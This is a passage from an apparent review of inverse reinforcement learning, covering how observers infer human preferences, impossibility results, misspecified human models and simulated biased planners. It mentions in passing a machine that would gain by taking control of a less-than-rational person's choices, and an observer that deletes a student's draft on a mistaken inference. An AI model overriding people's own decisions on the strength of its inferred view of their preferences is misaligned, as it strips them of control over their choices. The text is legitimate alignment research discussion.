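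L(R) = P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Maximum likelihood picks the R with the highest L(R), which is also the R with the lowest negative log-likelihood. Forecasters use the same score, but they know the payoffs and adjust the model, whereas someone inferring preferences fixes the model and adjusts the payoffs. A Bayesian observer also has a prior P(R), and combines the two:

P(R | choices) ∝ L(R) × P(R)

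Several reward functions usually fit the observed choices equally well. For example, the softmax rule depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward for every action leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), the best-fitting reward function is unique once the observer knows the reward for one reference action.

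Money can serve as the reference. Suppose someone is indifferent between $20 for sure and a 50 percent chance of a prize with no price tag, such as a signed book. If they care only about expected value, then 0.5 × X = 20, and the prize is worth $40 to them. Under prospect theory with the 1992 parameters, the even chance has a weight of 0.421, so

0.421 × X^0.88 = 20^0.88, which gives X = 20 × (1/0.421)^(1/0.88), or about $53.50

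| Human model | Inferred worth of the prize |
|---|---|
| Expected value | $40 |
| 1992 value curve, undistorted probabilities | $44 |
| 1992 weighting curve, no value curve | $48 |
| Both 1992 curves | $53.50 |
| The same, with an exponent of 0.67 instead of 0.88 | $73 |

A machine that shops for this person would not buy the book at $45 if it used the first model, but would if it used prospect theory. The last row uses the average curvature from Imai and colleagues' meta-analysis, so uncertainty about a single parameter can matter more than the choice between the two theories.

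The noise parameter β has no effect here, because an indifferent person takes the gamble half the time whatever β is. If the person took it 60 percent of the time, the prize inferred from the expected-value model would be $48 if β were 0.1 per dollar and $44 if β were 0.2.

A network pretrained on BEAST and fine-tuned on human choices could replace these formulas. The observer would run it on the gamble with a range of possible prize values, and keep the values for which the predicted choice rate matches the observed one. No published study appears to have done this. Bourgin and colleagues cite earlier work on learning a person's utility function from behaviour, but in their own experiments they only predict choices. In 2021, Ho and Griffiths suggested that future research combine learned and theory-driven models to infer intent.

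Anyone who tried it would face some difficulties. The network predicts a group's average choices, while the observer usually wants to know about one person. It handles single choices between gambles, but IRL mostly deals with sequences of actions. Its training also doesn't ensure that the predicted choice rate rises steadily with the value of the prize, so several very different values could fit the observed choices equally well.

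### Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

In the prize example, the observer had to choose a human model before drawing any conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot infer both the model and the preferences from behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner, which is the process a human model is meant to describe, turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. They assume that the observer already knows the person's policy π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so more data cannot help. The observer only has to find the planner and reward function that produced the policy, so that p(R) = π.

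The proof uses a planner p that returns π whatever its input. For any reward function R, p(R) = π, so every reward function fits the behaviour.

This matters for a machine that acts on what it infers. Its regret is how much worse it does, by the person's true reward function, than the best possible policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, for some reward function its regret is at least half the largest possible. If one of two buttons is worth 1 to the person and the other −1, pressing the wrong one has a regret of 2. A machine that cannot tell which is which can do no better than press one at random, with an expected regret of 1.

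Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, does not rule out a planner that ignores its input, even though such a planner looks contrived. Similar impossibility results in machine learning usually disappear if the learner has this preference. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and consider three absurd pairs that fit any policy π.

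| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Follow π whatever the rewards are | Zero everywhere |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for others |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for others |

The program for each absurd pair consists of a program for π and a few extra lines. No pair that fits can have a much shorter program than the shortest one for π, because applying the planner to the reward function produces π. The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation of π can be.

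A sensible explanation is probably longer because it has to specify how biased the person is in every situation. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the policy does not contain this information. They give evidence for this but do not prove it. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and individuals sometimes change their minds about which answer to a choice problem is rational.

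Simplicity also fails in a second way, which does not depend on that argument. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does what p would do with the opposite rewards, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The negated pair reverses both what a person wants and how they choose. A person who likes the signed book and chooses sensibly behaves just like one who dislikes it equally and always chooses what they like less. The second description is only two minus signs longer, so a preference for short programs cannot rule it out.

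The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program. The result therefore covers only languages that can briefly express operations such as negation and finding a maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem.

Their poker example is less contrived. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because of his confidence. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, and each is consistent with a reasonable judgment about Bob's cards. Watching her play a hand in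 which she knows Bob's cards would probably show which she wants, but only if the observer assumes that she would then act sensibly.

### Assumptions that make inference possible

People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

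The most common approach is to fix the planner, for instance by assuming Boltzmann rationality with a known β. Some ambiguity remains, but the observer can reduce it by watching the same person in other environments. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrations from a single environment, however many, leave parts of the reward function undetermined, while demonstrations from as few as two sufficiently different environments can determine it.

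Villin and colleagues also developed a method for choosing the most informative environments. In simulated mazes, a version of it needed 20 demonstrations to match the accuracy reached with 100 when the observer went through the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes whose goals were unreachable. In an open maze with unreachable goals, a simulated expert moves at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same. A real person might wander because they were bored or had not realised that the goals were unreachable, so the choice of what to observe also depends on the model of human behaviour.

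An observer can allow a family of planners with a few unknown parameters instead of fixing the planner completely. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models that play a game with a partner. It gives the preferences and the decision errors separate priors and uses Bayes' rule to estimate both from the same choices. This can work because every planner in the family tries to obtain what the player values, which excludes planners that ignore or reverse the rewards.

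Observers can also start with tasks in which they already know what people want. They learn a model of how people plan in those tasks and apply it to others, assuming that people plan the same way in both. Shah and colleagues tested this idea in 2019. Researchers can also teach people the rewards, as in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). Participants learned a reward function before stating any preferences, so the researchers could compare models of how people turn rewards into stated preferences.

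Armstrong and Mindermann suggest examining the decision process as well. If we could read Alice's reasoning as a computer program, we could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would still have to know what the program's variables stood for, which is hard when the program is a human brain.

A prior fitted to choice data helps infer preferences only if some rewards are known or assumed. BEAST and the networks trained on choices13k relate people's choices to stated payoffs, so they are human models only if we assume the participants wanted those payoffs. More choice data cannot confirm this assumption, because participants who wanted to lose money but consistently chose badly for that goal would have produced the same data and the same network.

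Nobody needs to take that possibility seriously, but the problem has a realistic version. Only 22 percent of people accepted an even chance of winning or losing $100. Those who refused may overestimate how bad a loss will feel, or losses may really matter more to them than gains. A network would predict 22 percent in either case. But if they are overestimating, an assistant that infers what people want should recommend an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100 to many who would refuse it, and if losses really matter more to them, it should not.

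A machine has more reason to overrule a person when it attributes more of that person's behavior to error. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine that maximized the inferred reward function of a less than rational person would gain by taking control of that person's choices. They describe a person as a planner and a reward function, which represents the value of deciding for oneself only if the reward function includes it.

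### How much a slightly wrong human model matters

Even with suitable assumptions, any human model will be somewhat wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues describe the reward function by parameters θ, such as the worth of a prize. The true value is θ*, and θ̃ is the maximum likelihood estimate. The person follows the policy π*, while the observer assumes π̃. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra negative log-likelihood per choice from predicting with π̃ instead of π*. If 22 percent of people take a gamble and the model predicts 50 percent, the divergence is about 0.17.

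Their negative theorem applies to any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any ε above zero. There is always a possible person whose behaviour diverges from the model by less than ε in every state and for every reward, and whose most likely actions are exactly the observed ones, but for whom

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ × (the largest possible squared distance between two values of θ)

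The ½ should be ¼. If θ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the estimate is 0.5, the squared error cannot exceed 0.25. The corrected result is still bad, since it allows an error of half the range.

In their illustration, actions lie between 0 and 1. People with θ near 0 prefer low actions, and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. An observer who sees only the action 1 infers that θ is near 1. But suppose that people with θ near 0 are also strongly attracted to a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, they will hardly ever act within it, so the divergence is very small. Within the interval, however, their actions are so concentrated that an observer who knew about this attraction would infer a θ near 0.

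Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide with the actions the observer happens to see. For more typical data they have a positive theorem, which requires both policies to be strongly log-concave in θ with a constant c. Averaged over the data sets a person might produce,

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence of π̃ from π* at the true θ*)

The average covers the states that the person visits. A better human model therefore always lowers the upper bound on the reward error. The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so halving the bound on the error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

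Strong log-concavity means that, as θ varies, the logarithm of each action's probability forms a single hill that curves downwards by at least c everywhere. The case of unlimited data shows why this helps. Let f(θ) be the average log-probability that the assumed model gives to the person's actions.

1. The estimate θ̃ is at the top of the hill. Because of the curvature, f(θ*) is lower than f(θ̃) by at least (c/2)·‖θ̃ − θ*‖².
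2. No model can predict the person better than the person's true choice probabilities do, and f(θ*) falls short of that limit by exactly the divergence. So f(θ*) is lower than f(θ̃) by at most the divergence.
3. Together, these give (c/2)·‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ divergence, which is the theorem.

This argument requires only the assumed model to be log-concave, which researchers can check. Hong and colleagues' proof for limited data also assumes that the real person's policy is log-concave, but nobody knows that policy.

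The limit on the error also depends on c, which is small when some choices are almost certain. Such choices provide little information about how strong a preference is. For a softmax choice between a prize with reward θ and a fixed alternative, with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the choice rate. If choice rates stay between 10 and 90 percent over the whole range of θ, c is 0.09, and a divergence of 0.01 limits the error to 0.47. If they range from 1 to 99 percent, c is about 0.01 and the limit is 1.42.

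Hong and colleagues explain the assumption with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them prefer vanilla. But they also give a simple case that violates it. A person in the middle of a three-by-three grid chooses a direction, and the value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. If the best other direction is worth 6, going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An observer who sees the person go up could explain it by either a low θ or a high one, and a small change in the human model could shift the estimate from one to the other. A neural network used as a human model could have many such ambiguities.

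The researchers also derived limits for particular biases. One concerns the discount factor γ, which is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later instead of now. If the person's factor is γ* and the model assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500. A divergence of 0.17 already means poor predictions, so the formula gives no useful guarantee here. The evidence that ordinary biases do little harm comes from experiments.

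The first experiments used three small grids. A simulated person could head for a distant goal or stop at a nearer square worth 1, and would get stuck on any lava square along the way. Thirty percent of moves went in an unintended direction. Some people underestimated this risk, and others gave too little weight to future rewards. The observer assumed neither bias and had to infer the goal's reward. In all three grids, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred reward, and the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

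Hong and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from the player's actions. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft, and others had not finished learning the game. The results were similar.

Finally, they recorded ten real players, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these players and used it as the "true" human. The observer's model mixed a near-optimal policy with the imitation, and the observer's error in locating the pad fell as the imitation's share rose.

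This is the closest published case to using a learned choice network as a human model. But the demonstrations came from the imitation policy, so at the end of the scale the observer's model was the same policy that generated them. The test shows that errors shrink smoothly as a model approaches the truth, though it does not show that a network trained on some players would recover the goals of others. Each experiment also had only one unknown number, with a known range.

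### Errors that standard human models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They allow any reward function, not just one defined by a few parameters, and measure error by how differently two reward functions rank policies. The distance between two reward functions is 0 if their rankings are identical and 1 if the rewards are exact opposites.

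They examine three human models. The first assumes that people act optimally, the second is Boltzmann rationality, and the third, maximal causal entropy, assumes that people maximize their reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions random. The table shows what guarantees an observer has under the last two.

| Error in the human model | Guarantee about the inferred reward function |
|---|---|
| Wrong amount of randomness, however large the error | It ranks all policies correctly |
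| Any small error in the predicted policy | None |
| Wrong discount factor, however small the error | None |
| Wrong beliefs about where actions lead, however small the error | None |

Assuming optimality is worse still, because two reward functions can have the same best policy but rank other policies differently. The inferred reward function can therefore be wrong even if the person acts optimally.

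The tolerance for the wrong β is useful because people's randomness varies with the setting. Thomas and colleagues estimated that where students choose an option 95 percent of the time, online workers choose it 76 percent of the time. An observer who applied a softmax model of the students to the workers would infer a difference in value about 39 percent as large as the real one, but would still correctly infer which option the workers prefer. That is enough to rank options but not to price the signed book, because the sure $20 fixes the scale. Villin and colleagues' performance measure also depends on scale, and in their results a wrong β adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed optimum.

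Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), found that a wrong β is the only error under which the Boltzmann model always ranks policies correctly. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), if the inferred reward function only needs to have the same best policies as the true one, the Boltzmann model also works under other kinds of noise, but not when people take a worse action more often than the best one.

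The second row of the table and Hong and colleagues' positive theorem seem to conflict because they measure error differently. Suppose the rewards of two options differ by 0.01. With β = 1, people choose the better one 50.25 percent of the time. If an observer's model is off by half a percentage point, the observer may conclude that the other option is better by 0.01. Hong and colleagues would count this as a tiny error of 0.02 in the difference. Skalse and Abate would give it the maximum distance of 1, because the preference is reversed.

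If the person is nearly indifferent, the reversal hardly matters to them. But someone with a strong preference who chooses very noisily would also have a choice rate close to 50 percent, and the observer cannot tell the two apart without knowing β. Skalse and Abate also criticize the positive theorem because it assumes that only one reward function fits the data best and does not establish when log-concavity holds in practice.

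The result on discount factors relies on rewards that nearly cancel out. Suppose visiting a place gives a reward of 990 immediately and −1,000 one step later, like a loan. For a person with a discount factor of 0.99, the two cancel, since 0.99 × 1,000 = 990. If the person also finds the visit slightly unpleasant, with a reward of −1, they will stay away. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.98 calculates that under the same rewards the visit is worth 990 − 980 − 1 = 9, and so expects the person to go. When the person stays away, the observer rejects the true reward function and infers a different one. The closer the two discount factors are, the larger the loan has to be, but a large enough loan always produces this error.

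Few people have wants of this kind, so the proof describes a worst case rather than a typical one. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding such reward functions might restore some guarantees, as long as the true one stays in the set. Hong and colleagues' experiments did this implicitly, because a single number for the goal or the landing pad can't represent rewards that cancel. The two papers therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest: a good human model is more reliable when the observer already knows most of the structure of what people want.

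A different model of human choice can also avoid the problem of mistaken beliefs. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) assumes that people judge each of two short stretches of behaviour by adding the rewards along it to their own estimate of how good its end point is. False beliefs about the world affect only that estimate, which the observer infers separately, so the observer can recover the reward function even if the beliefs are wrong. The result depends on people comparing options in this way.

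### People who are still learning

The results so far assume that a person's policy stays the same. Someone trying a new streaming service, though, may watch several genres before finding out which they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from the person's choices during this period without seeing how much the person enjoyed them.

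They first assume only that the person learns well enough that their average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then identify the best action simply by assuming at each step that it was the person's last action. Over the whole period, the observer's mistakes lose at most one unit of reward more than the person's.

But the observer cannot reliably learn anything else. Suppose a viewer watches only thrillers from the start. They may dislike every other genre or like all genres equally. Both possibilities fit the assumption, because the viewer never loses anything by watching a thriller. Any guess about the other genres will be wrong in at least one of these cases, and more data will not reduce the error. An assistant could recommend thrillers to this viewer, but if none were left, it would have no basis for choosing among the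 other genres.

People who make mistakes reveal more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a person who chooses by the softmax rule, using estimates of the rewards that gradually become accurate. If p(a) is the share of choices that have gone to action a, the observer can estimate

R(a) = (1/β) × (log p(a) − the average of log p over all actions)

If a viewer has chosen thrillers 60 percent of the time, comedies 30 percent and westerns 10 percent, then with β = 1 the estimates are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Only the differences between the estimates matter, since the formula sets their average to zero. The early choices reflect the viewer's mistaken ideas, but they count for less as the record grows. If the viewer's errors shrink fast enough, the observer's average error roughly halves each time the number of choices quadruples.

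The observer must know β, and the viewer must have tried every option at least once. The guarantee is also weak for options people rarely choose, because a small error in a small choice rate greatly changes its logarithm. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax rule is not a realistic account of limited human reasoning, since a person would need perfectly accurate values to follow it exactly. They leave more realistic learners to future work.

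## Reward inference from simulated people with known rewards

Researchers need a person's true reward function to measure the error in an inferred one, but they cannot observe it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that asking participants for their reward functions does not help, because the biases that affect their behaviour may also distort their reports. Researchers would therefore need a human model to interpret the reports before using them to test other human models, and the test would not reveal whether that first model was wrong.

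Simulating people avoids this problem because researchers write the reward functions themselves. They can also give each simulated person a single bias at a chosen strength, whereas real people have a mix of biases that experimenters don't control.

### Learning a bias instead of assuming it

A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes noisy rationality cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show that assuming the wrong bias is also risky. An observer who thinks the student overvalues short-term pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

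Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from behaviour. Their simulated people moved around random 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Each move had a chance of taking the person sideways instead of in the intended direction.

| Simulated person | Fault in planning | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Naive hyperbolic discounter | Overvalues immediate rewards and does not foresee doing so | Sets off for a large reward but stops at a smaller one on the way |
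| Sophisticated hyperbolic discounter | Overvalues immediate rewards but foresees it | Takes a longer, more dangerous route to avoid the temptation |
| Overconfident | Overestimates the chance that a move has its likeliest result | Takes the shortest route past dangerous squares |
| Underconfident | Underestimates that chance | Makes a long detour |
| Myopic | Plans only a few steps ahead | Goes to a nearby reward and never considers the best one |

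A hyperbolic discounter prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later prefers $100 that day to $110 the next. The researchers also simulated an optimal person, which brought the total to six, and then added a noisy version of each, for 12 simulated people.

An optimal person's plan satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a)·(r + γ·V(s′))

V(s) is the value of being in state s, P is the probability that action a leads to state s′, r is the reward for that step and γ is the discount factor. Value iteration starts with a guess at V and applies the equation repeatedly until the values converge.

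On a grid, each square's value depends only on its neighbours. A value iteration network imitates the calculation of these values with layers that combine neighbouring values and pick the best direction. It learns from data how to combine them, so it can also learn to plan badly in a particular way. Because the network is differentiable, gradient descent can fit either the network or the rewards to the person's behaviour while keeping the other fixed.

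Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a person's rewards and way of planning can't both be inferred from behavior without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues' two algorithms both assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and each adds one more assumption.

Algorithm 1 assumes that the observer knows the rewards in some tasks. It trains the network on 7,000 grids with known rewards, freezes it, and infers the rewards in another 1,000.

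Algorithm 2 assumes that the person is close to optimal. It trains the network to copy 7,000 simulated optimal policies and makes a first guess at the rewards. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies of the biased person. This is the same method as a cognitive model prior, with optimal planning in place of BEAST, and the strength of the prior is just as hard to control. In a podcast interview, Filan (2020) asked Shah why he had not penalized distance from the weights learned from optimal policies. Shah answered that starting from those weights was the first approach he thought of, and agreed that a penalty seemed better.

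Algorithm 1's known rewards are hard to obtain outside a simulation. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets should be exactly twice as good as one. That is true under expected utility theory but not under prospect theory, so even these "known" rewards depend on a human model. With prospect theory's 1992 weighting function, a 1 percent chance counts as 5.5 percent and a 2 percent chance as 8.1 percent, so the second ticket adds only about half as much as the first.

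### What learning gained and what it cost

Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred rewards and measuring the true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum. Each cell below gives the score for a person without noise, then for the noisy version. The first four methods used the value iteration network, and the last used an exact calculation that assumes near-optimal planning.

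| Simulated person | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87 / 9 | 74 / 91 | 87 / 91 | 89 / 91 | 98 / 9 |
| Naive | 86 / 53 | 74 / 77 | 91 / 99 | 88 / 76 | 96 / 48 |
| Sophisticated | 88 / 52 | 77 / 75 | 92 / 99 | 88 / 77 | 97 / 48 |
| Myopic | 83 / 78 | 77 / 91 | 81 / 96 | 83 / 92 | 88 / 83 |
| Overconfident | 88 / 7 | 71 / 84 | 82 / 79 | 87 / 86 | 98 / 9 |
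| Underconfident | 88 / 87 | 75 / 91 | 87 / 91 | 89 / 92 | 99 / 92 |
| Average | 87 / 47 | 75 / 85 | 87 / 92 | 87 / 86 | 96 / 48 |

Across all 12 people, Algorithm 1 averaged 89.5 percent and Algorithm 2 averaged 86.4, compared with 79.7 for assuming Boltzmann rationality and 67.0 for assuming optimality. But much of this advantage came from handling noise. An observer who knew only whether each person was noisy, and chose between the two fixed assumptions accordingly, would have averaged about 86 percent. Learning the particular bias therefore added about 4 points for Algorithm 1 and less than 1 point for Algorithm 2.

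The approximate planner lowered scores by more than that. For the optimal person, the exact planner scored 98.1 percent, compared with 86.9 for Algorithm 1 and 88.5 for Algorithm 2. (The paper's text gives 86.2 for Algorithm 2, but that figure is for a variant that adjusts the network and the rewards in turn.) The exact planner also beat both algorithms for every biased person without noise, although it made no allowance for bias. It did very badly with some noisy people, presumably because a method that assumes near-optimal planning has to treat random steps as deliberate.

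The network had only ten iterations, and Shah told Filan he thought this was too few for it to reproduce optimal value iteration. A wrong model of the human can also still score well. Shah and colleagues suggest that if a person eventually reaches the best square, an observer who assumes optimality can identify that square, go there and stay. Inferring the value of the other squares would be a harder test.

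Without the optimal starting point, Algorithm 2 earned only 2.6 percent of the possible reward, about what a random reward function would earn. But for all 12 people, this version best predicted their moves in new grids with the same rewards and different walls. It predicted 72 percent of the optimal person's moves, while the full Algorithm 2 predicted 64 percent and the exact planner 26 percent. These figures are low partly because several moves are often equally good. A wrong planner and wrong rewards can compensate for each other, so accurate predictions, even in new surroundings, don't guarantee that the inferred rewards are right.

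Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need a middle ground between learning everything from data and relying on known human biases. One option would be to start Algorithm 2 from a well-documented bias instead of optimal planning.

### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Chan and colleagues wanted to know how much an observer could learn with the right human model, so they used exact planners in every test except driving, which was too complex. They produced each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation.

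| Part of the equation | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | A softmax average | Boltzmann noise |
| Probabilities P | Raised to a power | Illusion of control |
| Probabilities P | Tilted towards good or bad results | Optimism or pessimism |
| Reward r | Losses weighted differently from gains | Loss aversion |
| Sum of present and future reward | Replaced by a maximum | Judging an experience by its peak |
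| Discounting | A smaller γ, a limited number of steps, or hyperbolic discounting | Myopia |

For the illusion of control, the person plans with

V(s) = max over a of Σ Pₙ(s′ | s, a)·(r + γ·V(s′))

where Pₙ is P raised to the power n and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a move works 80 percent of the time and otherwise slips to one side. With n = 2, the person believes it works 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94 percent of the time. With n = 0.5, they believe it works 67 percent of the time.

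For loss aversion, the equation becomes

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a)·(f(r) + γ·V(s′))

where f(r) is log(1 + r) for gains and −c·log(1 + |r|) for losses. If c is above 1, the person turns down an even chance of winning or losing $100.

The first tests used 20 random decision problems with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the person's bias exactly, watched up to 30 steps and updated by Bayes' rule. The score was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer finally assigned to the true reward function. Giving all 64 reward functions equal probability would score 4.16.

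Every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the observer learned more than from a rational person. Strong optimism was the most informative, followed by a weak sense of control (n = 0.1) and Boltzmann noise with β = 10. But many strengths made inference worse, especially the extreme ones, and the statistical comparison used only the best strength of each bias.

### Why mistakes can be informative

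A rational person may act the same way under different rewards. Suppose one action gives a reward of θ, which may be 1, 2 or 3, and the other gives none. A rational person always takes the first, so their choices reveal nothing about θ. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person takes it 73, 88 or 95 percent of the time, depending on θ, so an observer who sees enough choices can infer its value. Chan and colleagues use a case like this to prove that Boltzmann-rational choices can fully reveal a reward that rational choices reveal nothing about.

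The effect can occur without randomness. In a five-by-five grid with holes in the ice, the rational person always went around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a closer square was worth 1 or 0. A person who planned five steps ahead went to the closer square when it was worth 1, so their route showed whether they valued it.

Chan and colleagues' driving test is more realistic. A simulated driver is trying to merge into the right lane, where two slower cars are travelling, while keeping up speed. The observer has to infer which of four weights the driver gives to speed. Drivers planned three, five or seven steps of a tenth of a second each, so none looked more than 0.7 seconds ahead. Those that planned seven steps always merged between the two cars. Those that planned three or five did the same if they gave speed a low weight, but if they gave it a high weight, they tried to overtake the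 front car by going off the road.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true weight | Similarity of inferred and true rewards | Return from using the inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With four possible weights, 25 percent is no better than guessing. The last two columns come from a second inference method, and 1 is the best possible value in both. That method started its search from the true rewards, which made its task easier. The return varied much less than the similarity, so a machine could drive fairly well in this situation without knowing what the driver wanted. That knowledge would matter more in a new situation where drivers who want different things should act differently.

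Chan and colleagues suggest that people could even learn to act myopically when they demonstrate a task to a robot. The robot would have to know they were doing so.

### Treating a biased person as noisily rational

Next, Chan and colleagues had the observer assume Boltzmann rationality regardless of the person's actual bias. This harmed inference much more than any difference between the biases had, and could leave the observer worse off than making no inference. In the merging task, an observer who learns nothing gives the true weight a probability of 25 percent and has a log loss of 1.39. An observer who becomes confident in a wrong weight and lowers the true weight's probability to 5 percent has a log loss of 3.00.

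In the icy grid, for example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to enter the plan. The Boltzmann observer infers that the distant reward cannot be much larger. More observation makes this error worse because, as Shah explained to Filan, a Boltzmann model can explain a repeated mistake only as bad luck every time or as something the person wanted, and the second explanation soon becomes much more probable.

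Whether a wrong model is worse than none depends partly on how the results are scored. In Shah and colleagues' grids, acting on a reward function inferred under the Boltzmann assumption still earned 80 percent of the possible reward, while acting on a random one would earn about nothing. Log loss, by contrast, penalizes confident mistakes about the reward function even when they would hardly change what a machine does.

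An approximately correct model often beat the Boltzmann assumption. In many cases, the observer needed only the right type of bias and could be wrong about its strength. Even the exact type was not always necessary, since inference was still significantly better than with the Boltzmann model when the person planned a limited number of steps and the observer assumed a low discount factor, or the other way round. Skalse and Abate proved that a tiny error in the discount factor can ruin the inference. But their proof relies on rewards that nearly cancel out, which are unlikely to occur among a few dozen simple reward functions. Chan and colleagues add, however, that an observer needs a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

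### Later tests

Shah and colleagues expected their algorithms to improve as differentiable planners did. These planners have since become much stronger. *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents one that solves 100-by-100 mazes. It is still an open question whether such a planner would recover rewards as well as the exact planner did.

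In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) did without the planner. They reran Shah and colleagues' test 30 times with a network that infers rewards directly from a person's policy, and trained it on 5,000 grids with known rewards. The network came close to the maximum score for all 12 simulated people, and matched or beat Algorithm 1 for each of them. This overturns the more pessimistic half of the 2019 result by showing that, with enough examples, an observer can correct for an unknown bias without a theory of it. But like Algorithm 1, the method needs known rewards, so it does not help in the harder case that Algorithm 2 addresses.

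Schwarzer and colleagues also tested their approach on a simulated robot arm. Consistent errors did less harm than random ones. In the hardest demonstrations, the arm circled the mirror image of its goal, and the inferred rewards still brought a new arm 93 percent of the way to the true goal, averaged over time. This fits Chan and colleagues' account, because a fixed distortion need not destroy any information about the goal. But the approach needs a lot of data. On a harder task, picking up an object and moving it, the score was 0.78 with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states for each, compared with 0.90 when training on the true rewards. The score fell to 0.50 with 80 tasks, and to 0.02 when each of those had only 100 labelled states.

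*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual problem by inferring the bias from known rewards. Its simulated drivers noticed only some of the objects on the road, and some tended to overlook ice. The researchers first tried to explain such a driver with standard IRL, adding rewards for driving on ice and adjusting the noise and the discount factor, but this failed. The best-fitting driver was more erratic than the original, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and largely avoided one of two ice patches that the original crossed about equally often. Adding parameters does not necessarily fix a human model that omits the actual bias.

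With the right type of model, Banerjee and colleagues recovered the simulated drivers' tendencies to notice or ignore ice and traffic cones. The tendency to ignore parked cars was harder to estimate because the penalty for hitting one was so large that drivers usually attended to parked cars whatever their bias. In traffic scenes recorded on real roads, about 12 minutes of simulated driving was enough to estimate three other attentional biases.

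### Mixed and unknown biases

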